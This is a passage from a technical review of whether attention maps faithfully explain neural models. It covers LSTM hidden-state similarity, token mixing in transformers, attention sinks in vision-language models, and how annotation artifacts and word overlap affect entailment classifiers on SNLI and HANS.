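*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) found that an LSTM classifier gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation in Yelp reviews, where punctuation made up only 11.0% of the tokens. A full stop is useless for judging a restaurant, but its hidden state comes after the LSTM has read a whole sentence about the restaurant. The paper suggests that hidden states may summarize the context instead of describing their own words, which could explain some otherwise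 puzzling attention maps.

### Similar vectors make the weights matter less

If neighboring hidden states contain much the same information, it makes little difference which of them gets the weight. Suppose that two words have the vectors (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and that the output is 2*x* − *y*, where *x* and *y* are the entries of the context vector. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Vectors | Output with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Output with weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
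|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) | 1.07 | 0.83 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.7 | −0.7 |

Swapping the weights reverses the map in both rows, but the output changes by only 0.24 for the similar vectors, compared with 2.4 for the dissimilar ones. If LSTM states are like the similar vectors, that would explain why shuffling the weights often left predictions almost unchanged.

Mohankumar and colleagues measured the resemblance with conicity, the average cosine of the angle between each hidden state in a text and the mean of all the text's hidden states. Conicity is 1 if all the states point the same way. It is 0.999 for the similar pair above and 0.71 for the perpendicular pair. It falls as the number of perpendicular vectors rises, and for 14 of them, the length of an average SNLI premise, it is 1/√14, or about 0.27.

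Across the datasets, LSTM states had conicities between 0.43 and 0.77. On SNLI the figure was 0.56, compared with 0.27 for vectors pointing in random directions. So the states were clearly more alike than random vectors, but much less alike than the pair in the example.

The weights can still matter when conicity is high, because later layers can amplify small differences. If the output in the example were 20*x* − 20*y*, swapping the weights on the similar pair would change it from 1.6 to −1.6.

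### Training an LSTM to keep its states apart

Mohankumar and colleagues then built two LSTMs with more varied states. The Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new state the part that lies along the average of the earlier states. If the first state is (1, 0.9) and the next would have been (0.9, 1), the network replaces the second with about (−0.09, 0.10), which is perpendicular to the first. The Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary equations but adds conicity to the training loss, so training penalizes similarity between states as well as prediction errors.

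They tested both on SNLI with a single row of attention weights over the premise, as in the simpler model of Rocktäschel and colleagues.

| SNLI model | Accuracy | Conicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 78.23 | 0.56 |
| Diversity LSTM | 76.96 | 0.12 |
| Orthogonal LSTM | 76.46 | 0.27 |
| No recurrence | 75.35 | – |

Mohankumar and colleagues describe the accuracies as comparable. The drop is small in absolute terms, but recurrence had added only 2.9 points on SNLI, and the two modified models lost 1.3 and 1.8 of those points. Some of the mixing that makes the maps hard to interpret evidently helps the classifier. The Diversity LSTM's conicity is lower than that of random vectors, so some of its states must point in partly opposite directions.

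Attention did better on several tests in the modified models. Shuffling the weights now changed the output substantially, and on several datasets, erasing far fewer of the highest-weighted states was enough to change the prediction. The erasure result means more, because it depends on whether the top-ranked states were the ones that mattered. Shuffling moves weight between vectors, and when those vectors differ more, their average will nearly always change more, even if the original weights were badly placed.

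The share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. In another test, a separate program picked out a small set of words from which the classifier could predict nearly as accurately as it did from the full text. In sentences from film reviews, the ordinary LSTM gave those words 35% of its attention and the Diversity LSTM 62%. This test covered only tasks with a single text, so it didn't include entailment.

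The correlation between attention and gradient importance rose by about 65% on average across all datasets, but on SNLI it fell from 0.58 to 0.51, and the correlation with integrated gradients fell from 0.38 to 0.26. Both drops are small compared with the variation between sentence pairs (standard deviations of 0.33 to 0.40), and a different measure of agreement improved slightly. More varied states made the weights matter more, but for entailment it isn't clear that the weights became a better guide to the words the model depended on.

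Fifteen computer science graduates compared the ordinary and Diversity LSTMs' maps for 200 examples from each of four datasets. They preferred the Diversity LSTM's maps on all four, with the smallest margin on SNLI, where they chose them in 62.2% of cases. This is evidence that the Diversity LSTM's maps are more plausible, but the comparison did not test whether they are faithful.

These improvements are in networks trained differently, so they don't make the older maps more reliable. But the study offers a likely reason why attention in ordinary LSTMs did so poorly when researchers altered the weights.

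### Mixing in transformers

In a transformer, every layer replaces each word's vector with a new one that mixes in the vectors of other words. A map from the tenth layer shows attention between vectors that nine earlier layers have already mixed, although people usually label its rows and columns with the original words.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT, a 12-layer language model, in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). They calculated how strongly each vector responds to a small change in each input token and converted the results into shares that add up to 100%. A typical token's share of its own vector was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger share of the vector than the token itself in 30% of cases.

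The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal division would have given each token less than 2%. A word still had far more influence on its own vector than most other words did. Brunner and colleagues also recovered 93% of the original tokens from the last layer by applying a single learned matrix and finding the nearest match. A vector can therefore identify its word even though most of what it contains comes from the context. Most of that context came from nearby tokens, much as a grid cell's information comes mainly from nearby pixels. Labelling a row with the original word is reasonable, as long as readers don't assume the vector represents only that word.

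They also proved a stronger version of the claim that different weights can give the same result. Each attention head in BERT turns its weights into an output of 64 numbers per token. If a text has more than 65 tokens, the output isn't enough to determine the weights, and in general infinitely many other sets of weights give exactly the same output. The proof doesn't apply to an average SNLI pair, which has about 22 words, but it does apply to longer documents.

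Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. When they did this for Wikipedia passages, the middle layers no longer showed a peak of attention on the marker that separates sentences. That peak had not affected the output, so the raw map would have misled anyone who relied on it.

### Image patches that store something else

Many current vision-language models use a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each one as a token, and lets every token attend to every other. A token may therefore stop representing mainly its own patch, whereas the structure of a convolutional network ties each vector mainly to the area around its position.

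*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that some tokens stop describing their own patch. In DINOv2, a large vision transformer, about 2% of the tokens had vectors roughly ten times longer than the rest. These tokens were mostly in uniform background areas, where a patch looks like its neighbors and little is lost by overwriting its information. They showed up as bright spots in attention maps.

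Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what the tokens contained. A classifier could identify a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from one of the outliers. Outliers were better for identifying the type of aircraft in a photograph, with 79.1% accuracy compared with 17.1% for ordinary tokens. An outlier from a patch of empty sky could contain more information about the aircraft than an ordinary token elsewhere in the image. Someone who saw attention on the sky in the map might conclude that the network had missed the aircraft.

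To fix this, they added a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. Networks trained with registers no longer produced the outliers, and their attention maps became smoother. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the outliers to a small set of neurons and obtained similar results without retraining.

More generally, tokens can lose information about their position. According to *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could recover a patch's position from the early layers of two vision encoders but mostly not from the final ones. The language models that received these tokens then rebuilt the position information, which peaked around layer 12 in LLaVA-7B.

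### Attention sinks in vision-language models

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) described a related problem in the language model's attention to the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, certain image tokens received high weights whichever word the model was processing, so the same irrelevant spots had high weights for "knife" and "cup". Language models give similarly high weights to certain text tokens, called attention sinks, often the marker at the start of the input. The image sinks had extreme values in the same few entries of their vectors as that marker.

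When Kang and colleagues blocked the text from attending to these sink tokens, performance barely changed, but it fell considerably when they blocked the same number of random image tokens. The sinks had high weights, but the vectors those weights multiplied added very little. Most sinks lay in the background (90.5% in one dataset), but so did most image tokens in general (82.9%), so location doesn't reliably identify a sink.

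Some sinks do carry information, however. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) distinguished sinks that arise in the language model from outlier tokens that come from the vision encoder. In LLaVA-7B, both kinds received more than seven times as much attention per token as ordinary image tokens. When the researchers had the language model turn the encoder's outliers into words, it tended to name the main subject of the image, such as a cat. Giving the model only these tokens worked well for questions about the whole scene, while removing them improved answers about details. The weights on these tokens therefore matter, but a bright spot on the background represents a summary of the image rather than that patch of background.

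*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) disputes part of this account, reporting that language models largely disregard the encoder's outliers. It found that the language model's own sinks were nearly identical across images, with similarities above 0.95 even before the first layer, so these tokens can't reveal much about a particular image.

In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten recent models using questions about small details, for which annotators had drawn a box around the relevant object. In seven of the models, a few sinks received 24% to 81% of the attention on the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four sinks per image received 66%.

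In four of these models, Zhang and colleagues changed the sinks so that they no longer attracted attention. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, and most of the freed attention went to a sink in the text instead of to the relevant object. The maps changed much more than the answers. The share of images in which the most attended image token was inside the object's box rose from 0% to 47% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0% to 72% in InternVL3.5-8B. In the original maps, a handful of tokens that the answers hardly depended on had obscured useful information about the object's location.

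Where attention falls also depends on the layer. In examples from *SAGE* (2026), attention in the early and late layers stayed on the same regions whatever the question was. Attention in the middle layers moved to a menu board for a question about the price of an espresso and to a wall clock for one about the time.

Sinks don't explain every bad map. *AnswerMap* asked Qwen3-VL-4B to point at an object and checked whether the attention map was brighter there than at a random place. Even in the layer chosen as best, it was brighter only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. A few very bright tokens are unlikely to have caused this, because the test depends on which weight is larger, not on how much larger it is.

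Removing sinks isn't always safe, either. The other three models with strong sinks were versions of Gemma-4, in which most layers can attend only to a limited stretch of recent input. Their image sinks had vectors of ordinary size and supplied most of the attention output in those layers. Weakening the sinks changed the output of the 12-billion-parameter version far more than that of the other four models. Deleting the sinks from a Gemma-4 map would make it look more sensible but hide tokens that the model uses.

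## Are attention weights more informative when a model compares two sentences?

Attention weights can be more informative in this setting if information can pass between the two sentences only through the attention step. Replacing the weights in such a network reduces its accuracy to chance. But some entailment classifiers receive both sentences directly, and one of them worked almost as well with equal weights as with learned ones. Even when a network depends heavily on its attention weights, the highest weights may not mark the words that determined the label.

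### Attention as a gate

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that the dispute over attention had relied too much on classifiers that receive a single text, such as a film review. These classifiers score word *i* from its hidden state **h**ᵢ:

*e*ᵢ = **w** · tanh(*A***h**ᵢ + **b**)

After training, **w**, *A* and **b** are fixed, so each word's score depends only on its own hidden state. The attention step therefore resembles a gate, which multiplies a vector by a number computed from that same vector. The main difference from an ordinary gate is that softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so each word's weight also depends on the other words' scores.

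With two texts, the score has another term:

*e*ᵢ = **w** · tanh(*A***p**ᵢ + *B***q**)

Here **p**ᵢ is the hidden state of premise word *i*, and **q** is the last hidden state of the hypothesis. The same premise can now get different weights with different hypotheses, so the weights carry information from one sentence to the other. Vashishth and colleagues concluded that weights can reflect a model's reasoning in tasks with two texts but not in tasks with one.

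The algebra helps explain why a single-text classifier can manage without attention, since other layers can presumably learn to filter words too. But it doesn't show that attention weights are uninformative when they act as gates. If a gate multiplies a word's vector by 0.01, that vector contributes very little to the average, whether we call the number a gate value or an attention weight.

### Changing the weights on entailment data

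Vashishth and colleagues then replaced the learned weights with equal, random or shuffled ones. In some versions they did this during both training and testing, so the rest of the network could adapt, and in others only during testing. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Weights | Film reviews (IMDb) | SNLI | SNLI, based on Rocktäschel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 90.7 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
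| Even, training and testing | 89.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Random, training and testing | 90.1 | 34.1 | 33.8 |
| Even, testing only | 84.4 | 32.8 | 32.7 |
| Shuffled, testing only | 85.6 | 34.7 | 36.4 |

SNLI has three labels of nearly equal frequency, so guessing would score about 33%. Vashishth and colleagues took the drop to that score as evidence that attention is crucial in entailment models, which would make its weights more worth interpreting.

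A simpler explanation for such a complete collapse is that fixing the weights cuts the classifier off from the hypothesis. In the SNLI model as described, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the premise vectors, and the hypothesis affects that average only through the weights. The premise alone gives almost no clue to the label, because SNLI's workers wrote one hypothesis for each label for every premise.

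The result shows that the weights carried information about the hypothesis, but they could have done so without falling on relevant words. For example, the network could put its weight on the first word of the premise for entailment and on the last word for contradiction. The classifier could learn to infer the label from the position of the weight, and shuffling the weights would destroy that information just as thoroughly.

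The last column has the same problem. Rocktäschel and colleagues' original model also passed the last hidden state of the hypothesis directly to the classifier, so uniform attention weights could hardly have reduced it to guessing. The rebuilt version apparently omitted this connection.

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) used an LSTM classifier that receives both sentences. It applies attention to each sentence separately, then passes on the two context vectors with their difference and product. Accuracy on SNLI was 80.7% with learned weights and 80.4% with equal weights. The gap was also small on MultiNLI, an entailment dataset with more varied text (0.8 points), and on Quora question pairs (0.1 points). By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, there is little point in interpreting this model's attention maps.

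The importance of attention therefore depends on what it does in the particular network, not just on whether the task has two texts. DistilBERT, a small transformer, relies on attention to move information between words, and making its attention weights equal lowered its SNLI accuracy from 87.1% to 77.0%. Some of that loss may be because the network was pretrained with ordinary attention.

Translation is a fairer test of the weights, because an evenly weighted average still gives the decoder information from the whole source sentence. When Vashishth and colleagues trained an English–German translator with even weights, its BLEU score fell from 31.3 to 20.9, so choosing where to attend evidently mattered for that translator.

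### What people can judge by reading the maps

Vashishth and colleagues also had people read attention maps, though not for entailment. They used IMDb film reviews and bAbI, a set of simple question-answering tasks. For each dataset, they mixed 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights. Annotators judged whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to the model's prediction.

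| | Weights judged meaningful | Predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb, original weights | 84% | 91% |
| IMDb, shuffled weights | 12% | 84% |
| bAbI, original weights | 98.5% | 98% |
| bAbI, shuffled weights | 22% | 24% |

Shuffling made most of the maps look meaningless in both tasks, but it seriously worsened the predictions only in bAbI. Vashishth and colleagues concluded that attention reflects the model's reasoning in tasks with paired inputs.

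Manual reading can show that the highest weights usually fall on words people consider relevant, which makes the maps plausible but not necessarily faithful. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but none of them could see what the network had used. The evidence that the weights influenced the output is in the last column, and collecting it required no annotators. It has the same weakness as the SNLI result if the bAbI model also connected its two texts only through the weights.

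Among the shuffled bAbI examples, the model was right in 43% of those whose weights happened to look meaningful and in 19% of the rest. On IMDb, the figures were 79% and 85%. So which words got the weight seems to have mattered in bAbI, although only 22% of its shuffled examples had weights that looked meaningful.

Entailment maps would be harder to judge this way. In the example of the kid in the garden, Ghaeini and colleagues found similar, sensible-looking maps for all three labels.

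### Similar maps, different gradients

Ghaeini and colleagues also compared two sizes of the ESIM classifier, with vectors of 50 and 300 numbers. They paired the hypothesis "A man ordered a book" with two premises, one in which John ordered a book from Amazon and one in which Mary did. The smaller model chose neutral for both premises. The larger one correctly chose entailment for John and contradiction for Mary.

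The two models' attention maps looked much alike, and the weights linking "man" to each name were not very different. To see how the models used these links, Ghaeini and colleagues calculated attention saliency, the gradient importance of each attention score:

saliency of *e*ᵢⱼ = |∂*S* / ∂*e*ᵢⱼ|

*S* is the model's score for the label it chose, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the attention score for premise word *i* and hypothesis word *j* before softmax. The most important attention scores involved "ordered" in the smaller model and linked "man" with "John" or "Mary" in the larger one.

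A simplified case shows how equal weights can have different gradients. Take only the weights for the hypothesis word "man", and suppose that *S* is the weighted average of an amount *s*ᵢ from each premise word. Then

∂*S* / ∂*e*ᵢ = αᵢ(*s*ᵢ − *S*)

The gradient is large when a word has a high weight and its amount differs from the average. (The numbers below are invented.)

| Premise word | Weight in both models | Amount, small model | Gradient, small model | Amount, large model | Gradient, large model |
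|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.48 |
| ordered | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.24 |
| book | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.24 |

The small and large models have identical attention maps. Moving weight between the words changes nothing in the small model, because they all supply the same amount, but in the large model *S* is 2.4 and depends on how much weight "John" gets.

The formula also shows a weakness of attention saliency: a low value can mean either that a link is unimportant or that it already has nearly all the attention weight. If the large model gave "John" a weight of 0.98 and the other words 0.01 each, the model's score would depend almost entirely on "John". Yet the gradient for "John" would drop from 0.48 to 0.06, because a small change in its attention score would barely change the weights.

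Attention saliency measures how the output would respond if the attention shifted, whereas Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed and used gradients to measure how the output responds to the words. Ghaeini and colleagues did not check their saliency maps by removing the links that the maps highlighted.

### When explanation methods disagree

If attention is a doubtful guide to importance, an obvious way to test it is to compare it with other methods. Neely and colleagues examined whether those methods agree among themselves. Three of them were:

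- LIME, which masks words at random many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs.
- Integrated gradients, which averages the gradients at steps between a blank input and the real one.
- DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity on the real input with its activity on a blank one.

They also tested two closely related methods. Like Jain and Wallace, they used Kendall's τ to compare the word rankings, for 500 test examples from each dataset. The table shows their results averaged over the three methods listed.

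| Dataset | LSTM: attention with the others | LSTM: the others among themselves | DistilBERT: attention with the others | DistilBERT: the others among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| SNLI | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| MultiNLI | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Quora | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

On film reviews, the LSTM's attention weights agree with the other methods clearly less than those methods agree with one another, but on SNLI they agree slightly more. DistilBERT's attention weights, combined across all layers, also agree slightly more with the other methods than those methods do with one another, on all four datasets.

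These results undermine any test that judges one method by its agreement with another. If integrated gradients ranks the words badly, comparing other rankings with it will favor one with the same faults over a perfect one. When the methods correlate at only about 0.2, at most one of them can be close to an ideal ranking, and the correlations don't show which.

Neely and colleagues also doubt that there is always a single ideal ranking of words by importance, especially with two texts. The contradiction between "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog is sleeping in his bed" depends on both "swims" and "sleeping", so two methods could rank these words in opposite orders and be equally faithful.

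Correlations like the modest ones Jain and Wallace found on SNLI are therefore weak evidence for or against attention, whether they are low or high. In *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2021) trained a classifier to keep its predictions stable when they disturbed its attention scores. On SNLI, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.741 to 0.808, which they counted as better interpretability. The maps may have become more faithful, but the higher correlation can't establish that. These figures look higher than Jain and Wallace's partly because they are Pearson correlations. Unlike Kendall's τ, which Jain and Wallace used, a Pearson correlation can depend mostly on a few words with large values.

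Disagreement between these methods still matters to anyone using them, since someone who ran a different one might have blamed a different word. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued that developers who want to find the most relevant input words should use methods designed for that purpose. Such methods usually follow the whole path from input to output, while an attention weight describes only one point along it. Bastings and Filippova also asked why researchers who evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients don't just use the gradients. This is a strong argument against making attention the default, but because the methods disagree on SNLI, a developer would still have to decide which alternative to trust.

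### Comparison with words that people marked

Attention maps can be checked against human judgements of which words matter. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) showed paid workers a sentence pair with its label and asked them to highlight the words essential to that label, then write an explanation. For entailment, workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise, and for contradiction, at least one in each sentence. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. A map that covers only the premise, like the simpler one of Rocktäschel and colleagues, therefore cannot match any highlights on neutral pairs.

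DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, included e-SNLI in a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights. They measured agreement with the highlights by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every highlighted word ranks above every other word. They also used two tests of faithfulness:

comprehensiveness = *p*(all words) − *p*(all words except the top-ranked ones)

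sufficiency = *p*(all words) − *p*(top-ranked words only)

Here *p* is the probability of the label the model originally predicted. Suppose a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 for the swimming dog. If removing "swims" and "sleeping" lowers the probability to 0.4, comprehensiveness is 0.5. If keeping only those two words gives 0.8, sufficiency is 0.1. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues averaged both over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

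| Ranking on e-SNLI | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On e-SNLI, attention was only slightly better than random at finding the highlighted words or those whose removal affected the prediction, and worse than random at finding words sufficient for the prediction. LIME did best on all three measures. DeYoung and colleagues thought attention tended to be plausible but not faithful across their datasets, although on e-SNLI it was not very plausible either.

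Bastings and Filippova point out that removing words in such tests leaves fragments unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall for that reason alone. The random ranking partly controls for this, because it produces similarly strange fragments.

The network joined the two sentences into one text, passed it through BERT and an LSTM, and then computed a single row of weights, so it was not a word-by-word entailment model. By the time it computed the weights, each vector contained a good deal of information from other words, and the attention step resembled the gate in a single-text classifier. The scores are poor for this kind of attention, but they don't measure how well a grid linking the two sentences would have done.

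Attention between two texts has not matched human highlights well either. On e-SNLI, Nguyen and colleagues found only a loose relationship between the two. *Rationalizing Text Matching* (2020) compared attention with a method that links only a few parts of the two texts, using MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset in ERASER. Overlap with the human highlights was between 17 and 21 out of 100 for attention and between 32 and 37 for the sparse links, though accuracy on the task was about the same. Sharpening attention reduced the share of words it selected from 45% to 30% but did not improve the overlap, so selecting too many words was not the only problem.

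### Training attention on the marked words

People can also use the highlights to train the attention weights, as Liu and colleagues did with boxes in captioning. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) tried this with an LSTM classifier in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*. On e-SNLI, the model's attention moved closer to the highlights, but its accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to the annotators' instructions, which discouraged highlighting words that both sentences share, although a classifier may need to match those words.

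Simply rewarding sparse attention was no better. At one setting, the network put its attention on "with" in the premise and "rug" in the hypothesis, and its F1 score across the dataset fell from 0.815 to about 0.793.

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) had more success with BERT. They took their target words from the workers' written explanations, which often repeat shared words. The explanation for the swimming dog was "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims", so "dog" was a target along with "sleeping" and "swims". They trained only three attention heads in the last layer to attend to these words. Averaged over 25 training runs, SNLI accuracy rose from 89.77% to 90.17%.

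They also trained a version with the targets shuffled among the words of each sentence, and its accuracy fell to 89.50%, so the gain came from directing attention to particular words, not merely from constraining the weights. This is some evidence that attention to relevant words can help an entailment model, but it does not show that the words with the highest weights determined any particular label, since BERT's other heads could still attend elsewhere.

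## Does matching words across two sentences show reasoning about entailment?

Matching words is part of judging entailment, but an attention map that links the right words doesn't show that the model reasoned from those links. Classifiers given only the hypothesis correctly label about two thirds of SNLI pairs, so a model could reach the right label from the hypothesis alone even when its map links related words across the two sentences. Classifiers built around matching also tend to choose entailment when the words match, even if the hypothesis reverses who did what to whom.

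### Labels from the hypothesis alone

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on SNLI's hypotheses and labels, without the premises. It scored 67.0% on the test set, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with an LSTM and reached 69.0%. On MultiNLI, the two classifiers scored between 52% and 56%, well above the 35% for always choosing the most common label.

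An SNLI hypothesis can hint at its label even without the caption, because many of the workers who wrote the hypotheses used the same tricks. "A man is asleep" is true of some photographs and false of others, but workers had to write a false sentence for every caption. Most captions describe people doing something, so an easy way to contradict one is to write that the person is sleeping. Many captions mention dogs, so workers wrote about cats. For entailment, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral hypotheses, they added a detail or a motive that the caption didn't settle. For example, given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker added that she was helping to provide for her family.

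Poliak and colleagues calculated how often a hypothesis containing a given word has a particular label.

| Word in the hypothesis | Label | Share of hypotheses with that label |
|---|---|---|
| instrument | Entailment | 90% |
| tall | Neutral | 93% |
| because | Neutral | 83% |
| sleeping | Contradiction | 88% |
| cat | Contradiction | 84% |
| Nobody | Contradiction | 100% |

Researchers call such patterns annotation artifacts. SNLI's instructions to annotators may have encouraged some of them. The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became indicators of entailment.

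No single word accounts for much of the 67%. Of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction, none occurs in more than 3.2% of contradictory hypotheses. The classifiers probably combined many weak clues. Length was also available as a clue, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

### What the artifacts mean for the maps

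*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the example of "A boy in a large pool" with the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool". Every hypothesis containing "nobody is" in that study's data was a contradiction, so a model could label this pair correctly from "Nobody" alone. A word-by-word map would probably still match "pool" with "pool" and perhaps "Nobody" with "boy". Beside the correct label, the map would make it look as if the model had found the contradiction by comparing the two sentences. The network of Rocktäschel and colleagues could easily use this shortcut, because the last hidden state of the hypothesis went directly to the classifier.

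A sensible attention map and a correct label therefore aren't enough to show reasoning. Still, the 2015 model must have used the premise for many pairs, because it scored 83.5%, while hypothesis-only classifiers, including recent ones, score around 70%. Some of the information about the premise could have come through the second LSTM's starting state instead of through attention.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested later attention models. They called a test pair Easy if their hypothesis-only classifier labelled it correctly and Hard if it didn't. The table gives accuracy in percent.

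| Model | All pairs | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 |

They concluded that these models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap of more than 20 points is consistent with that, although Hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons too. The scores on Hard pairs also suggest that the models used more than artifacts, because a model that made the same guesses as the hypothesis-only classifier would score zero there, and these two scored about 70%.

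A more direct test is to keep the hypothesis and change the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this with RoBERTa, a transformer, in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI from hypotheses alone and 91% from both sentences. They took pairs that simpler models had labelled correctly and rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise set in a lush green field, so they rewrote the premise to put the girl and her ox in the Sahara.

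RoBERTa labelled 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs correctly. A model that received both sentences but mostly counted words and short phrases scored 16%, partly because the researchers had selected pairs that such models got right before the edit. RoBERTa's accuracy was lowest, at 42%, when a neutral hypothesis had become an entailment. On the whole, it had learned to use the premise despite the artifacts in its training data. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models given the full input still rely on such cues. A high hypothesis-only score suggests that a dataset contains these cues, but each model trained on it has to be tested separately to see whether it relies on them.

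### The same words with a different meaning

A low hypothesis-only score wouldn't rule out shortcuts either, because a cue can depend on both sentences. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) showed this by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, so that only the combination revealed the label.

Word overlap is a natural cue for entailment. In SNLI, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailments but only 0.2% of other pairs. Since the three labels are about equally common, roughly 96% of pairs with this full overlap are entailments. A network could do well on these pairs by choosing entailment whenever every hypothesis word had a match in the premise, and its attention map would show exactly those matches.

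McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to catch models that judge entailment by matching words. It contains 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. The hypothesis always consists of words from the premise, but it follows from the premise in only half of the pairs. They tested models trained on MultiNLI, in which 2,158 pairs support the word-overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. The table shows percent accuracy on MultiNLI, on HANS pairs from all the templates that rearrange the premise's words, and on the subset of those pairs with a passive premise.

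| Model | MultiNLI | Rearranged, entailment | Rearranged, no entailment | Passive, entailment | Passive, no entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 16 | 100 | 0 |

All three models chose entailment almost every time. Online workers averaged 76% on HANS, and three people with a background in linguistics averaged 97%. The workers were about equally accurate on entailments and non-entailments, so their mistakes don't seem to come from relying on word overlap.

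McCoy and colleagues did not test the model of Rocktäschel and colleagues. The most similar model they tested was ESIM, introduced in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016). ESIM computes its attention weights from hidden states, so information about word order was available to it.

### One pair, two premises

Take the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". It follows from "The actor was paid by the doctor", but not from "The doctor was paid by the actor". Suppose a network gives a score of 3 to identical words and 0 to different ones, and leave out "the" for simplicity. (The scores are invented.) Softmax then gives these weights for the second premise, where there is no entailment:

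| Hypothesis word | doctor | was | paid | by | actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| paid | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| actor | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.83 |

For the first premise, the "doctor" and "actor" columns swap and every weight stays the same. Both maps match each word of the hypothesis with the same word in the premise. The map for the false conclusion may even look better, because its bright squares form a neat diagonal from top left to bottom right.

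Rocktäschel and colleagues considered it a success that their maps matched the words of reordered sentences. This matching is useful on SNLI, where a hypothesis built from the premise's words is nearly always an entailment, but it doesn't help distinguish these two premises.

Alignment only selects which words to compare, so a useful match can link different words, as with the "cat" and "dog" match that Wang and Jiang defended. A network could similarly align "doctor" in the hypothesis with "actor" in the second premise, since each is the person who pays in its sentence. That map would show why the hypothesis doesn't follow, although most people would call it a mistake.

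ESIM's failure on HANS seems to come mainly from its training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, ESIM scored at least 99% in every category on new sentences from the same templates. They then repeated the test with some templates left out of the training set. When the added passives were all entailed or all non-entailed, ESIM got every passive with the other label wrong. It had apparently learned to give passives a fixed label instead of working out who did what to whom. It did better at rejecting simple swaps, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" with "The lawyer saw the doctor", scoring 100% on them without having trained on that template.

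### A classifier that decides from aligned words

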